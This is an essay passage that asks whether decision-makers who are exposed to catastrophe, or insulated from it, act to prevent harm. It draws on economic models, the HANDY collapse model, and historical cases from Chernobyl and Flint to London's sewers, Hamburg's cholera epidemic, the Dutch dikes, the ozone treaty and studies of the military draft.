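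A refuge that does not work can have the same effect if she trusts it. Suppose the shelter would cut her loss by only 5 percent. She still buys it and skips the safety work, and her true total is 57.5 million, which is worse than if she had done nothing.

The arithmetic is simple, but economists have found it hard to turn into a general law. According to Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016), Ehrlich and Becker are best known for the idea that people substitute between self-insurance and insurance bought from a company. Ehrlich and Becker also thought that bought insurance could encourage people to make a loss less likely, if the insurer charged careful customers less. Bunker companies don't give discounts to customers who make the world safer, so buying a bunker doesn't create that incentive.

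Someone who particularly dreads the worst case is harder to predict than the woman in the example. If she pays for safety work and the disaster still comes, she has lost the money as well, whereas a refuge helps her when things are worst. She might therefore lean even further towards the refuge. In *The prevention puzzle*, Bleichrodt (2022) reviewed fifty years of research on Ehrlich and Becker's model and found that it gives surprisingly few clear predictions about how much people will spend on prevention.

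### Leaving instead of complaining

Rich people can also withhold their influence. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why this matters in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers of a failing service can leave it, which he called exit, or press the people in charge to fix it, which he called voice. He had wondered why the Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though they were losing freight to lorries. The railways could rely on public money, so losing customers did them little harm, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained most effectively.

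Hirschman saw the same danger in public schools. Parents who care most about quality and can afford private schools are often the first to move their children there. The public schools then lose their most demanding critics, and the parents who remain have less money and fewer political connections. A minister whose family uses private doctors, filtered water and guarded streets has likewise stopped relying on several public services, even if he still runs them.

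People who leave do not always stop complaining. Hirschman noted that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, and that some public services are impossible to leave completely. A father who pays for a private school still lives among people who went to public schools. The owner of a refuge is in a similar position if she expects to come out one day and needs a working society when she does.

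### The HANDY model

Wealth often only delays harm. In *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014) built a mathematical model in which this delay plays a large part. They started from a standard model of wolves and rabbits, in which the wolves multiply while rabbits are plentiful and die off after eating too many of them. In HANDY, people replace the wolves and nature replaces the rabbits. Unlike wolves, people can store a surplus, and a small class can control it.

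The model has four equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

- Commoners: dC/dt = bC − mC
- Elites: dE/dt = bE − nE
- Nature: dN/dt = gN(K − N) − rCN
- Wealth: dW/dt = rCN − (commoners' consumption) − (elites' consumption)

The term dC/dt is the yearly change in the number of commoners. Both classes grow through births at rate b (the two rates can differ, but are the same in most runs) and shrink through deaths, at rate m for commoners and n for elites. Nature regrows at a speed that depends on g, up to a maximum of K. Commoners use it up at a rate of r per worker, and everything they take goes into the store of wealth. Both classes live from this store, but only the commoners add to it. Each commoner receives a subsistence wage, and each member of the elite receives κ times as much, where κ is 10 or 100 in the unequal societies.

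Famine begins when the store falls below a threshold, which rises with population and consumption per person. Everyone's ration then shrinks in the same proportion. If the store is at half the threshold and elite rations are 100 times those of commoners (κ = 100), a commoner receives half of what he needs and a member of the elite fifty times what he needs. Well-fed people die at a rate of 1 percent a year, and the rate rises towards 7 percent as rations approach zero. Commoners on half rations die at 4 percent a year, so with births at 3 percent their numbers fall while the elite still grows by 2 percent a year. The elite does not go hungry until the store has shrunk to a hundredth of the threshold.

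Motesharrei and colleagues first ran the model without an elite. At the best rate of depletion, the population rose smoothly to the largest number that nature could support and stayed there. At two and a half times that rate, it overshot that number, then rose and fell before settling. At four times, it went through endless booms and crashes, and at five and a half times, nature and people both disappeared permanently. Even without an elite, stored wealth delayed the fall in population, because people could live off their savings and keep growing in number after nature had declined.

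Motesharrei and colleagues then took the society that had settled smoothly and added a tiny elite, one person for every 100,000 commoners, with κ at 100. For about 500 years, it looked nearly identical to the society without an elite. Then the elite grew large enough to drain the store, and the commoners starved. With nobody left to work, the elite starved too, while nature recovered. When the depletion rate was fifteen times the optimum for an equal society, the society collapsed only about 250 years after the commoners outgrew what nature could support. The researchers did find unequal societies that lasted, but only after reducing κ to 10 and making the elite's birth rate less than a third of the commoners'.

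The 2014 paper "Human and Nature Dynamics (HANDY)" suggests that its simulations of collapsing societies might explain why past elites seemed not to notice that their societies were failing. In the simulations, a "buffer of wealth" lets the elite carry on as usual while commoners are already dying. Anyone who opposes reform can also point to centuries in which nothing went wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but it does not come from the equations. Nobody in HANDY notices danger or makes decisions, and κ and r stay constant throughout each run, so an elite that feared collapse would behave exactly like one that had never considered it. In the runs, wealth can delay the harm for a long time, but whether real people would use that delay to ignore the danger is a question about psychology and politics.

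Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, tested whether the result depends on the particular equations. They called a society elite-dominated if the elite's growth rate is always at least as high as the commoners'. They proved that both classes eventually die out in every version of HANDY with this feature, whatever its other parameter values. They then proved the same result for any model of such a society that meets five general conditions. The number of commoners supporting each member of the elite can never rise, and it falls whenever food is scarce enough to stop the commoners' growth but not the elite's, so no stable balance is possible.

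One of the five conditions is that the elite depends entirely on food that commoners gather. Akhavan and Yorke pointed out that an elite with its own outside supply of food could keep growing while the commoners died out. They also found that a society can avoid collapse and settle into a stable state if some members of the elite regularly become commoners, as younger sons did where the eldest inherited everything. They warned that their models may not apply where people can plan their population growth and use of resources, which a worried elite would try to do.

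HANDY received a lot of press attention before publication and harsh criticism soon after. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist at Utah State University whose work the paper cites repeatedly, objected in Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped Collapse Study* that the paper never defines collapse and lumps together different events, including the collapse of societies without hierarchies. He said there is no evidence that elite consumption caused any ancient society to collapse. If he is right, the model assumes what its users want to learn from it. Tainter also observed that theories of collapse tend to follow the worries of their time, from class conflict during the Cold War to climate change and then inequality.

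Other critics told Discover that the paper exaggerated how fragile societies are. Steve Rayner, an anthropologist at Oxford, pointed out that Chinese civilization is about 4,000 years old and that ancient Egypt lasted nearly 3,000 years. Motesharrei and colleagues offered Easter Island as a case in which people exhausted nature, but Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, say that recent research has disproved the story of a great population crash there. They still think the model is worth studying and have extended it, though their version has only one class of people.

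Motesharrei and colleagues said from the start that HANDY was for thought experiments and did not describe actual cases. It is useful as a thought experiment because it clearly shows that an elite can be fully exposed to a catastrophe in the long run and still not experience it personally until too late. Evidence of what insulated people actually do has to come from history.

### The Maya and the Greenland Norse

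Between about 760 and 910, one after another, the Maya cities of the southern lowlands, in and around modern northern Guatemala, stopped putting up dated monuments. Most of their people eventually left. In Diamond's account, insulation let the kings keep fighting each other while the forest disappeared. He says they failed to notice that the commoners were becoming malnourished, and had bought themselves "the privilege of being the last to starve". On this view, taxes protected the kings as long as the commoners had anything left to give, and the kings did nothing effective about the harm.

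Archaeologists dispute most of this. Lori Wright and Christine White's 1996 review of evidence from Maya bones and teeth found no general decline in health before the collapse. In *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection responding to Diamond, Patricia McAnany and Tomás Gallareta Negrón stress that the southern cities emptied over more than a century, that people moved elsewhere, that cities further north flourished, and that millions of Maya are alive today. The main thing that ended in the south was a form of government in which kings claimed a special relationship with the gods.

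A king who claims to bring rain can lose his authority in a drought long before he runs short of food. At many sites, the royal court seems to have vanished while farmers still lived nearby. The kings may have been the first to lose their position despite being the last to go hungry. If so, they were badly exposed, though to a different harm from the one their subjects suffered.

Diamond told a similar story about Greenland. Norse settlers arrived in the 980s and stayed for more than four centuries. Their chiefs and bishops held the best pastures and the most cattle, and exported walrus ivory to pay for church bells, stained glass and other luxuries from Europe. The climate grew colder and trade declined. The smaller of the two settlements was empty by about 1400, and the larger one by the later fifteenth century. Diamond argued that chiefs blocked changes that would have threatened their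 standing, such as importing more iron and fewer luxuries or learning from the Inuit. He imagined starving people from poorer farms crowding into Gardar, the bishop's rich estate, and killing the last of its cattle, though nobody has found evidence that this happened.

In *Questioning Collapse*, the archaeologist Joel Berglund doubted that Norse Greenland had failed in the way Diamond described. The Greenlanders left few valuables behind, which looks more like an orderly departure than a sudden disaster. Chemical analysis of their bones also indicates that they came to eat much more seal and other seafood over the centuries. The settlement as a whole was adapting, regardless of its chiefs' views. Some of the damage Diamond described also did not require insulated chiefs. History News Network's *Why Civilizations Decline* quotes a 2005 essay in which he blamed the worst soil erosion in medieval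 Greenland and Iceland on pig farmers, who lived on the land they were ruining.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies societal collapse, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that early states and empires were systems for extracting food and labour from farmers, and that growing inequality left these societies too weak to withstand droughts, invasions and other shocks. He also argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people. Skeletons from several periods suggest that people became taller and healthier after a state fell, because they no longer had to feed its rulers. Kemp accepts some exceptions, such as the parts of the Roman Empire that had come to depend on long-distance trade.

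If Kemp is right, rulers often had more to lose from collapse than their subjects did. Their failure to prevent it is then evidence against the idea that exposed elites will save themselves, and gives less support to Diamond's claim that insulation was the problem. But both accounts could be true, because a ruler who is safe from the early damage, such as hunger in the villages, may ignore the signs of a later collapse in which he will lose his throne.

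To show that insulation caused the neglect, we would need a similar society whose rulers shared their subjects' hardships. Diamond's best candidate is Tikopia, a Pacific island of about five square kilometres, where the chiefs worked their own gardens and the islanders kept their population steady for centuries. But Tikopia, unlike a Maya kingdom, was small enough for everyone to see most of it, so its size could explain the difference just as well as its chiefs' habits could.

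### Clean air and safe food for China's leaders

The Chinese leadership is a more recent and much better documented example. In 2011, Andrew Jacobs reported in the New York Times that Broad Group, a Chinese manufacturer, was advertising its air purifiers by naming the officials who used them. At least 200 of its machines were cleaning the air in places such as the Great Hall of the People and Zhongnanhai, the walled compound where the country's top leaders work. Beijing's public air reports then left out the finest and most dangerous particles, so residents who wanted to know about these had to rely on a monitor on the roof of the American embassy.

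Since the 1950s, special farms and inspectors have also supplied senior officials with produce that meets stricter standards than anything in ordinary shops. This arrangement was in place in 2008, when dairy suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical, to milk to make it appear to contain more protein. About 300,000 infants fell ill and at least six died. The government prosecuted the people responsible and passed a new food safety law the next year, but scandals continued. In 2024, a Beijing newspaper reported that tankers were carrying fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between.

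The response to air pollution was different. Beijing began to publish hourly readings of fine particles in January 2012. A year later, pollution in the city exceeded the top of the US embassy's air quality index, and the public was furious. The government adopted a national plan in September 2013, and Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution the following March. Officials closed factories and replaced coal with gas, sometimes so hastily that villagers went without heating. Beijing's average level of fine particles fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017 and 33 in 2021.

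The purifiers cannot explain this change, because the leaders had them both before and after 2013. They might help to explain why the change took so long, but other explanations are at least as good, since local officials earned promotion through economic growth and heavy industry employed millions of people. By 2013, though, the public had the figures and had become angry, which threatened the party's hold on power in a way that purifiers could not prevent.

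The faster improvement in air than in food is at most suggestive evidence for Ehrlich and Becker's reasoning. Leaders may have had more reason to clean the air, because they can filter it only indoors, whereas they can avoid ordinary food altogether. But smoke may also be easier to control, since one power station can account for a large share of a city's smoke, while food comes from millions of small farms and workshops that are much harder to inspect.

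### Kyiv after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded early on 26 April 1986, about 100 kilometres north of Kyiv. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the following afternoon. They told the Soviet public nothing until the evening of 28 April, after Sweden had detected the fallout, and then gave only a few sentences. On 30 April, radiation in Kyiv rose sharply as the wind turned towards the city. The May Day parade went ahead the next morning, with children marching in it. Ukraine's health minister did not advise people to close their windows and wash their floors until about ten days after the explosion.

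Some people were better protected than others after the Chernobyl disaster. The leaders in Moscow were some 700 kilometres away. Many people in Kyiv believed that well-connected families had quietly sent their children out of the city first, and crowds filled the railway stations in early May partly because of such stories. The protection extended to food and lasted much longer than the first emergency. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya later published secret government papers with instructions to mix one part contaminated meat with ten parts clean meat and to sell the sausages across much of the Soviet Union, but not in Moscow.

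The parade is strong evidence against the idea that officials kept quiet because they and their children were safe. Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the head of the Communist Party in Ukraine, stood on the open-air platform with his grandson. The historian Serhii Plokhy writes in *Chernobyl* (2018) that Shcherbytsky said Mikhail Gorbachev had threatened to expel him from the party if the parade went badly. The director of the power station, Viktor Bryukhanov, lived in Pripyat with his wife, yet he sent his superiors reassuring radiation figures on the first morning.

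These men made worse a danger they shared. They may not have grasped how bad it was, since many officials had learned in their training that Soviet reactors could not explode. They also had more immediate fears than a cancer that might appear in twenty years, because an official who spread panic could lose his career that week. Secrecy and obedience therefore explain the slow response of Shcherbytsky and Bryukhanov much better than insulation does.

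Insulation better explains what Moscow did. The leaders there wanted calm, and they would not breathe the air in Kyiv. In the first half of May, Moscow's leading radiation experts saw no need to move Kyiv's children, but Ukraine's leaders, who lived in the city, ended the school year early to send hundreds of thousands of children away for the summer. This is roughly what Diamond would predict. Still, the leaders in Kyiv also knew more about the mood of the city, and by then rumours and departures were making the old policy impossible to maintain.

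### Flint's water

In April 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing its own from the Flint River. The city was nearly bankrupt, and an emergency manager appointed by the state's governor was running it in place of the elected council. The switch was meant to save money until a new pipeline was ready. The river water was more corrosive than Detroit's lake water, and the city did not add the chemicals that would have stopped it from dissolving lead out of old pipes. Residents soon complained about the water's colour and smell, and about the rashes it gave them.

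By October 2014, the city's river water was rusting engine parts at a General Motors plant in Flint. The company arranged to buy Lake Huron water through a neighbouring township instead. The emergency manager agreed, although the 
switch cost the city about 400,000 dollars a year in lost revenue. Officials kept telling residents that the river water was safe to drink. In January 2015, the state put coolers of bottled water in its Flint office building so that employees did not have to rely on the tap. Nearly 100,000 residents remained on river water until October 2015, a year after the plant stopped using it.

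By then the damage was serious. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, found that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had risen from 2.4 to 4.9 percent after the switch. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia that spreads through water systems, had killed at least twelve people.

General Motors did what Hirschman would have expected. It was the most powerful customer in the city, and once it had clean water it had no business reason to use its influence for the remaining customers. If it had been unable to leave, it might have pressed the state to restore the Detroit supply for everyone. But it might equally have installed better filters at the plant, because its complaint was about chloride, which rusts metal, and nobody had yet shown that the water was poisoning children. Its departure also gave officials a very public warning, which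 a quiet complaint might not have done.

The officials' insulation probably mattered more. Residents objected constantly, at meetings, in protests and through the city council, which voted 7 to 1 in March 2015 to return to Detroit's water. The emergency manager refused because of the cost. He answered to the governor, and Flint's voters could not remove him. The state's environmental regulators, who worked mostly in Lansing, the state capital, had misread the federal rule on lead and then spent months defending their mistake. An independent task force appointed by the governor put most of the blame on them in 2016. Incompetence and a shortage of money would have caused some of the delay anyway, but an emergency manager facing election in Flint would have found it far harder to refuse.

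One official in Lansing did have a personal stake. In October 2014, after General Motors had stopped using Flint River water, an adviser to the governor suggested by email that the city return to Detroit's water. The governor's chief lawyer, Michael Gadola, agreed that it should do so as soon as possible, and mentioned that his mother lived in Flint and was drinking the water. The emergency manager thought the switch too expensive, the governor's office did not overrule him, and the city stayed on river water for another year.

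## What decision-makers did when they were exposed

One worried official could not change Flint's water supply, but larger groups of rich and powerful people have sometimes paid for protection that covered everyone. The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan tried to explain when they do.

### Paying for everyone's protection

*Zorg en de staat* (De Swaan 1989, the Dutch edition of *In Care of the State*, 1988) traces how people in Western Europe and the United States came to pay collectively for schools, sewers, health care and pensions. De Swaan explains much of this by the self-interest of the rich. In crowded cities, the poverty around them exposed them to infection, theft and riots. A wealthy household could not control these dangers alone, so it had a reason to help pay for arrangements that also covered the poor.

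De Swaan, Manor and colleagues (2000) argued in *Elite Perceptions of the Poor* that members of an elite act on poverty only if they see that it affects their own lives, accept some responsibility for it, and believe that a workable remedy exists. The theory also assumes that individual elite households can't protect themselves on their own.

Even people who meet all these conditions would rather let someone else pay. De Swaan described how medieval priests got round this by organising charity in public, where rich families could see how much the others gave. Towns later had the same problem, because a town that fed vagrants would attract its neighbours' vagrants too. Many towns ended up cooperating because they misjudged the cost of workhouses, which they built in the false belief that the inmates would earn their keep. By the time they discovered the mistake, the workhouses were standing,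 and central governments provided money to keep them open.

For cities, de Swaan's main example was cholera, which can kill within hours. De Swaan wrote that in 1832 it killed about 18,000 people in England and as many in Paris alone. The poor died most often, but the rich did not feel safe either, and an epidemic could nearly halt trade. City governments emptied the worst slums and scrubbed the streets. As soon as the danger seemed over, they stopped and either dissolved the new health boards or took away their powers. According to de Swaan, the same happened after the 1849 epidemic.

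Families who could afford it moved to a cleaner district instead. De Swaan called this the dominant strategy of nineteenth-century city dwellers. It unintentionally made water and drainage systems easier to build, because nearly every household in the new districts was willing to pay for them, and a company could lay pipes without worrying about neighbours who refused to subscribe. The residents also wanted water closets, which need running water and a drain. Poor districts got pipes last, when the mains were already in place and extending them cost little. By then, officials also had statistics showing how many lives clean water saved.

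De Swaan concluded that the wish to prevent epidemics set the tone of the public debate, but that the desire for private comfort largely determined when and where the pipes were laid. Fear of cholera gave the reformers their best arguments, but much of the money came from people who wanted an indoor toilet. This makes it harder to draw hope from his theory.

Cholera in Rotterdam fits his theory even less well. Visscher (1998), in *De Rotterdamse zorg om de cholera in 1866 en 1867*, tested the theory on the epidemics there and found almost no influential collective action. Few members of the upper class fell ill, and most poorer residents felt threatened by the city council's tentative hygiene measures. The council took some steps, such as redistributing drinking water, but mainly for financial reasons. De Swaan had used the Dutch struggle against cholera as a leading example, so this counts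 against his historical account. It counts less against his conditions, because rich people who saw few of their friends die had little reason to think they were in danger.

### Elites who feel safe

*Elite Perceptions of Poverty and Inequality*, a 2005 book edited by Reis and Moore, examined how elites in Bangladesh, Brazil, Haiti, the Philippines and South Africa thought about the poor. It found that the fears that had moved rich Europeans a century earlier were weak among these elites or had taken a different form.

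Some of the results had appeared earlier in *Elites, Poverty, and Development* (Hossain, Moore and colleagues, 1999), which reported on interviews with about 100 members of the elite in Bangladesh and about 100 in South Africa. Almost half of the Bangladeshis saw no connection between poor migrants and crime, and almost none feared disease or unrest. When the interviewers asked whether tuberculosis had anything to do with bad living conditions, the Bangladeshis all said that smoking caused it. Most of the South Africans had never considered that diseases of the poor might reach them, and the question surprised them. They worried a lot about crime, but white South Africans had alarms, fortified houses and private guards.

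Hossain and colleagues thought these elites' lack of concern about disease was probably a mistake. Tuberculosis and malaria were becoming harder to treat, and rich families had daily contact with servants who lived in poor districts. If the researchers were right, the elites were exposed and did not believe it. But the elites' confidence was partly justified, since a private hospital does improve a patient's chances.

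During a cholera outbreak in north-eastern Brazil in 1993, rich residents of Fortaleza's Aldeota district treated their private wells with chlorine and told their children not to play with poorer children. They also dismissed maids and cooks who lived in infected neighbourhoods. These measures lowered the risk for their own households, but the dismissed servants lost their wages.

*Poverty in the Eyes of Brazilian Elites* (Reis, 2010) draws on a 1990s survey of about 300 politicians, senior officials, business leaders and union leaders, and on later long interviews with 80 members of the elite. Just over half of those who answered named violence, crime or insecurity as the worst result of poverty in large cities. In the same survey, 85.5 percent thought free basic education for all was both desirable and feasible. But the interviewees refused to pay more tax for it. Even politicians and top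 officials spoke of the state as something distant that ought to act. Reis concluded that Brazil's elite saw the danger and believed in a remedy, but felt no responsibility for bringing it about.

In the survey, land reform was the most popular way to reduce inequality, with 31 percent of the answers. This seemed odd, because fear of land reform had helped to justify the military coup of 1964. In the interviews, Reis learned that it appealed to people largely as a way to send the poor back to the countryside, which would have moved the danger somewhere else.

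Brazil did reduce poverty considerably in the following decade. Economic growth and higher minimum wages helped, as did Bolsa Família, a programme of cash payments that began in 2003 under a president who had grown up poor. Elections probably contributed more to this than any fear of the poor among the people Reis had interviewed.

British elites around 1900 needed healthy soldiers, which gave them a stake in the health of the poor whether or not the poor could infect them. According to Hossain and colleagues, the army had to reject 8,000 out of 11,000 volunteers for the Boer War because they were unfit. Alarm about this helped to bring in free school meals and health care for mothers and infants. This incentive has since weakened, because modern armies need far fewer people.

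### London's Great Stink

In London, exposed politicians acted very fast, but only after a long delay. Three cholera epidemics between 1831 and 1854 killed more than 30,000 Londoners. Water closets had meanwhile made the Thames filthier, because they emptied into sewers built for rainwater. Parliament created the Metropolitan Board of Works in 1855 to deal with the problem. Its engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, soon planned large sewers to catch the waste before it reached the river and carry it east of the city. But the Board and the government argued for two years about where the sewers should discharge and who should pay.

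In June 1858, hot weather made the Thames stink so badly that staff at the Houses of Parliament, which stand on its bank, hung curtains soaked in chloride of lime over the windows. Some members wanted Parliament to move elsewhere. On 15 July Benjamin Disraeli, the chancellor of the exchequer, introduced a bill that let the Metropolitan Board of Works borrow 3 million pounds and choose its own scheme for London's sewers. It became law eighteen days later.

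The members of Parliament were probably frightened as well as uncomfortable. Many doctors believed that foul air, or miasma, caused cholera, so a smell in a committee room seemed to threaten the lives of everyone in it. Although this theory was wrong, removing the sewage was the right thing to do. De Swaan pointed out that the miasma theory led to a far more radical and effective programme than the theory of contagion. People who believed in contagion tended to avoid the sick and look after their own health, whereas those who feared foul air wanted to clean the whole city.

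The smell explains why Parliament acted that July, when the deaths of many poorer Londoners had not settled the argument. But Parliament could not have acted in eighteen days without an engineer, a nearly finished plan and a public body that could borrow. London's ratepayers would repay the loan, so members from elsewhere could vote for it without charging their own constituents.

Wider voting rights are another possible cause of sanitary reform. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that letting more people vote pushed British politicians towards spending on public goods such as sewers. This may explain much of what other towns did later in the century, but it cannot explain the law of 1858, which passed before the next large extension of the vote in 1867.

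The sewers eventually protected people who had no influence, but those people had to wait. Cholera returned in 1866 and killed more than 5,500 Londoners, most of them in the East End. The Board had not finished the sewers there, and the local water company had been supplying water from uncovered reservoirs.

### Cholera in Hamburg

Merchants and property owners ran Hamburg, a largely self-governing city within the German Empire. The city pumped its drinking water straight from the Elbe. Engineers had proposed sand filters in the 1870s, but the two chambers of its government argued for years about the cost and only agreed to build them in 1890. Altona, the Prussian town next door, took its water from the Elbe downstream of Hamburg's sewers and had filtered it for decades.

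Cholera broke out in August 1892, before the filters were ready. The authorities waited about a week to admit it, although doctors were already seeing cases. About 8,600 of Hamburg's roughly 600,000 people died, according to Richard Evans's *Death in Hamburg* (1987), the standard history. Altona had far fewer deaths, even where its houses stood across the street from Hamburg's.

The merchants' livelihood also depended on the port, which gave them a reason not to accept that cholera spread from person to person, since foreign governments would then quarantine Hamburg's ships. Hossain and colleagues wrote that the city's elite clung to the miasma theory long after it had lost credibility elsewhere, because trade mattered so much to them. Belief in miasma had helped to produce London's sewer system, but thirty years later it helped people in Hamburg to put off precautions that would have been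 bad for business.

The merchants were also less exposed than they might seem. Evans found that death rates fell steeply as income rose. Rich families could leave the city, and those who stayed had servants to boil the water. Property owners would have had to pay much of the cost of the filters, while most of the people who drank the water had no say, because a man had to pay a fee to become a citizen and vote. A defender of the hope drawn from shared exposure could fairly argue that Hamburg was not a test of that hope, because the exposure was not equally shared.

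Still, the epidemic was a disaster for the merchants. Ports around the world turned their ships away, and the city's reputation suffered badly. The government hurried to finish the filters, which began working in May 1893, and later cleared some of the worst slums. The city did not widen the vote until 1896, so democracy cannot explain the filters. The government probably acted because of pressure from Berlin, the shock of the deaths, and the discovery that an epidemic could reduce trade more than the precautions against it.

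### Dikes in the Netherlands

Diamond heard his Dutch example from friends while they were driving him through a polder, an area of low land drained and surrounded by dikes. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm pushed the North Sea over and through the dikes in the south-west, and 1,836 people died. The government appointed a commission within three weeks. Parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958, and engineers then closed most of the sea inlets with dams and movable barriers, finishing the last large barrier, near Rotterdam, in 1997.

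People who mattered in national politics were in real danger. Much of the country's population and industry lies behind the dikes of South Holland, and one of those dikes nearly gave way that night at Nieuwerkerk aan den IJssel. On the mayor's orders, the skipper Arie Evegroen steered his barge into the gap and blocked it.

But the Dutch elite had been just as exposed in 1952. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water authority, had been warning since the 1930s that the dikes in the south-west were too low. A government commission had studied the problem, and van Veen had drawn up plans to close the inlets. War delayed the work, and afterwards the country spent its money on reconstruction and defence. Similarly, Cornelis Lely, an engineer and politician, had published a plan in 1891 to dam the Zuiderzee, a large inlet in the north, but parliament didn't approve it until 1918, two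 years after a flood.

Shared exposure cannot by itself explain the timing, since it was there before and after each flood. It may explain why the Dutch responded to the floods so thoroughly. But the Netherlands also had water boards, local bodies that had taxed landowners to maintain dikes since the Middle Ages, so it already had a way to make everyone contribute. The works were also good value. The mathematician David van Dantzig helped the commission weigh the cost of higher dikes against the losses from floods. For the most populous part of the country, the commission chose a level that the sea should exceed only about once in 10,000 years.

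Diamond's friends also exaggerated when they said that wealth made no difference. In the 1953 flood, labourers' thin-walled cottages collapsed more easily than solid farmhouses. The rich were exposed enough to have a strong interest in good dikes, but they were safer than their poorer neighbours when the dikes failed.

### The ozone layer

London, Hamburg and the Netherlands acted after people had suffered a harm they could see or smell, but governments acted to protect the ozone layer mostly because of a forecast. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy this ozone. In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica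 was disappearing every spring.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to cut their use of CFCs by half before the end of the century, and later amendments ended almost all production in rich countries by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The negotiators agreed before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone loss, and long before anyone could count the extra cancers.

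No country could protect the ozone layer above it on its own. Most leaders of the countries that made CFCs were fair-skinned, which put them among the people at highest risk of skin cancer. Surgeons had removed skin cancers from President Ronald Reagan's nose. But individuals could protect themselves cheaply, and in 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, Reagan's interior secretary, preferred hats, sunglasses and sunscreen to a treaty. The suggestion was ridiculed, and Reagan approved a strong American position in the negotiations. There is little evidence that his own skin cancers affected his decision.

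The costs and benefits are a better explanation. The American government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits of about 3.6 trillion by 2075. It also estimated that the country would gain more than a trillion dollars even if it made the cuts alone, so it did not need to trust its rivals before acting. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, got only about 2 percent of its sales from them and expected to sell the substitutes. After opposing regulation for years, it came out in favour of international limits in 1986.

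The disagreement between the United States and its allies also suggests that business interests mattered more than leaders' personal exposure. Britain and France resisted deep cuts during the negotiations, although their ministers were no better protected from the sun than Reagan's cabinet. Their chemical companies exported CFCs and feared losing those sales. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, so American companies wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits. If personal exposure had been the main cause, the two sides should have taken similar positions from the start.

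The treaty shows that governments can act together against a worldwide danger before it has done most of its harm. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so at great expense. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain one of the world's largest chemical companies, but a company that makes only the dangerous product would have to give up its whole business.

### Sons, daughters and the draft

In historical cases, the effect of exposure is hard to separate from everything else that happened at the same time. A better test would compare decision-makers who face the same choice at the same moment and differ only in what they personally stand to lose. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, found such a comparison in the American Congress. During the two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam, the government could draft young men but not young women, so legislators with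 draft-age sons had a child at risk and those with daughters of the same age did not. Parents do not choose a child's sex, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

The researchers collected the family details of nearly 4,000 members and, according to The Intercept (2017), examined 249 votes connected with conscription. Having a draft-age son rather than a draft-age daughter lowered a legislator's support for conscription by 7 to 11 percentage points. If 60 out of 100 legislators with draft-age daughters voted for a bill, about 49 to 53 out of 100 with draft-age sons would. The Intercept, which reported on an early draft, gave the effect as 10 to 17 percent. The two results may be much the same, since a fall from 60 to 53 is seven percentage points but nearly 12 percent of 60.

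Support for conscription recovered once a legislator's son became too old for the draft. This makes it easier to rule out other explanations, such as that raising a boy may make a man more peaceful or give him a closer view of what young men fear. A legislator still has a son and knows the son's friends after the son passes draft age, so the recovery more likely happened because the army could no longer take the son.

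This is the best evidence that personal exposure changes what powerful people do, and it supports the claim that exposure gives them some motive to be careful. An effect of this size can decide a close vote. In August 1941, the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to extend the service of drafted soldiers.

Most legislators with draft-age sons nevertheless voted the same way they would have if they had had daughters instead. They may have thought the war necessary, or expected their sons to volunteer anyway. Some could perhaps have found their sons safe postings. Voting against conscription also isn't quite the same as voting for peace, since the country could still fight with volunteers. A legislator would then have protected his own son while other people's sons fought.

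The US government once assigned exposure by chance. On 1 December 1969, officials drew birth dates to decide the order in which the army would call up young men for Vietnam. Men with low numbers were likely to be sent, and those with high numbers were safe. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used a study that interviewed final-year high school students in 1965 and again in 1973. By then, men with low numbers had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers. They were also more likely to have abandoned the party they had supported as teenagers.

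The effect appeared only among men who had been planning to go to college. This makes sense, because the draft had usually spared men while they were students, and a low lottery number meant they could no longer count on avoiding it. Researchers disagree about how long the effects lasted, and some later studies of lottery-age men have found no lasting difference in their politics.

These men had no power over the war, so the lottery cannot show how an elite would behave. It does show that a personal threat can change a person's political opinions as well as his private plans. Young men who feared the draft joined the National Guard, looked for sympathetic doctors or left for Canada, and none of these choices made the war less likely to continue.

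Factory owners who live near their own chimneys would make another good test. Pascual Berrone and his colleagues came close to one in 2010, when they compared the toxic emissions of 194 American companies between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies polluted less than others, and the difference was greatest at the local level. The owners may have wanted clean air for their own children, but Berrone and his colleagues thought the families were protecting their reputation and their ties to the place. Among companies without a controlling family, those whose chief executives owned more shares polluted more, but owning shares exposes an executive much more directly to the company's profits than to its pollution.

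It is hard to know how far this applies to a danger that has never occurred. Legislators and young men did respond before they or their sons were harmed, but they already knew that soldiers die in wars. Newspapers printed the numbers of the dead, and the draft rules set out who could be called. A legislator who hears that a new technology might kill his son must first decide whether to believe it, and having a son does not help him judge the evidence.

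The comparison worked because some legislators had sons at risk and others had only daughters. Researchers could not repeat it for a catastrophe that threatened everyone, because there would be no unexposed group. They can still compare legislators who believe in the danger with those who do not, but beliefs are not randomly assigned. Legislators who worry about a new technology may have been more cautious to begin with.

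## Nuclear weapons and the leaders who would die in a war

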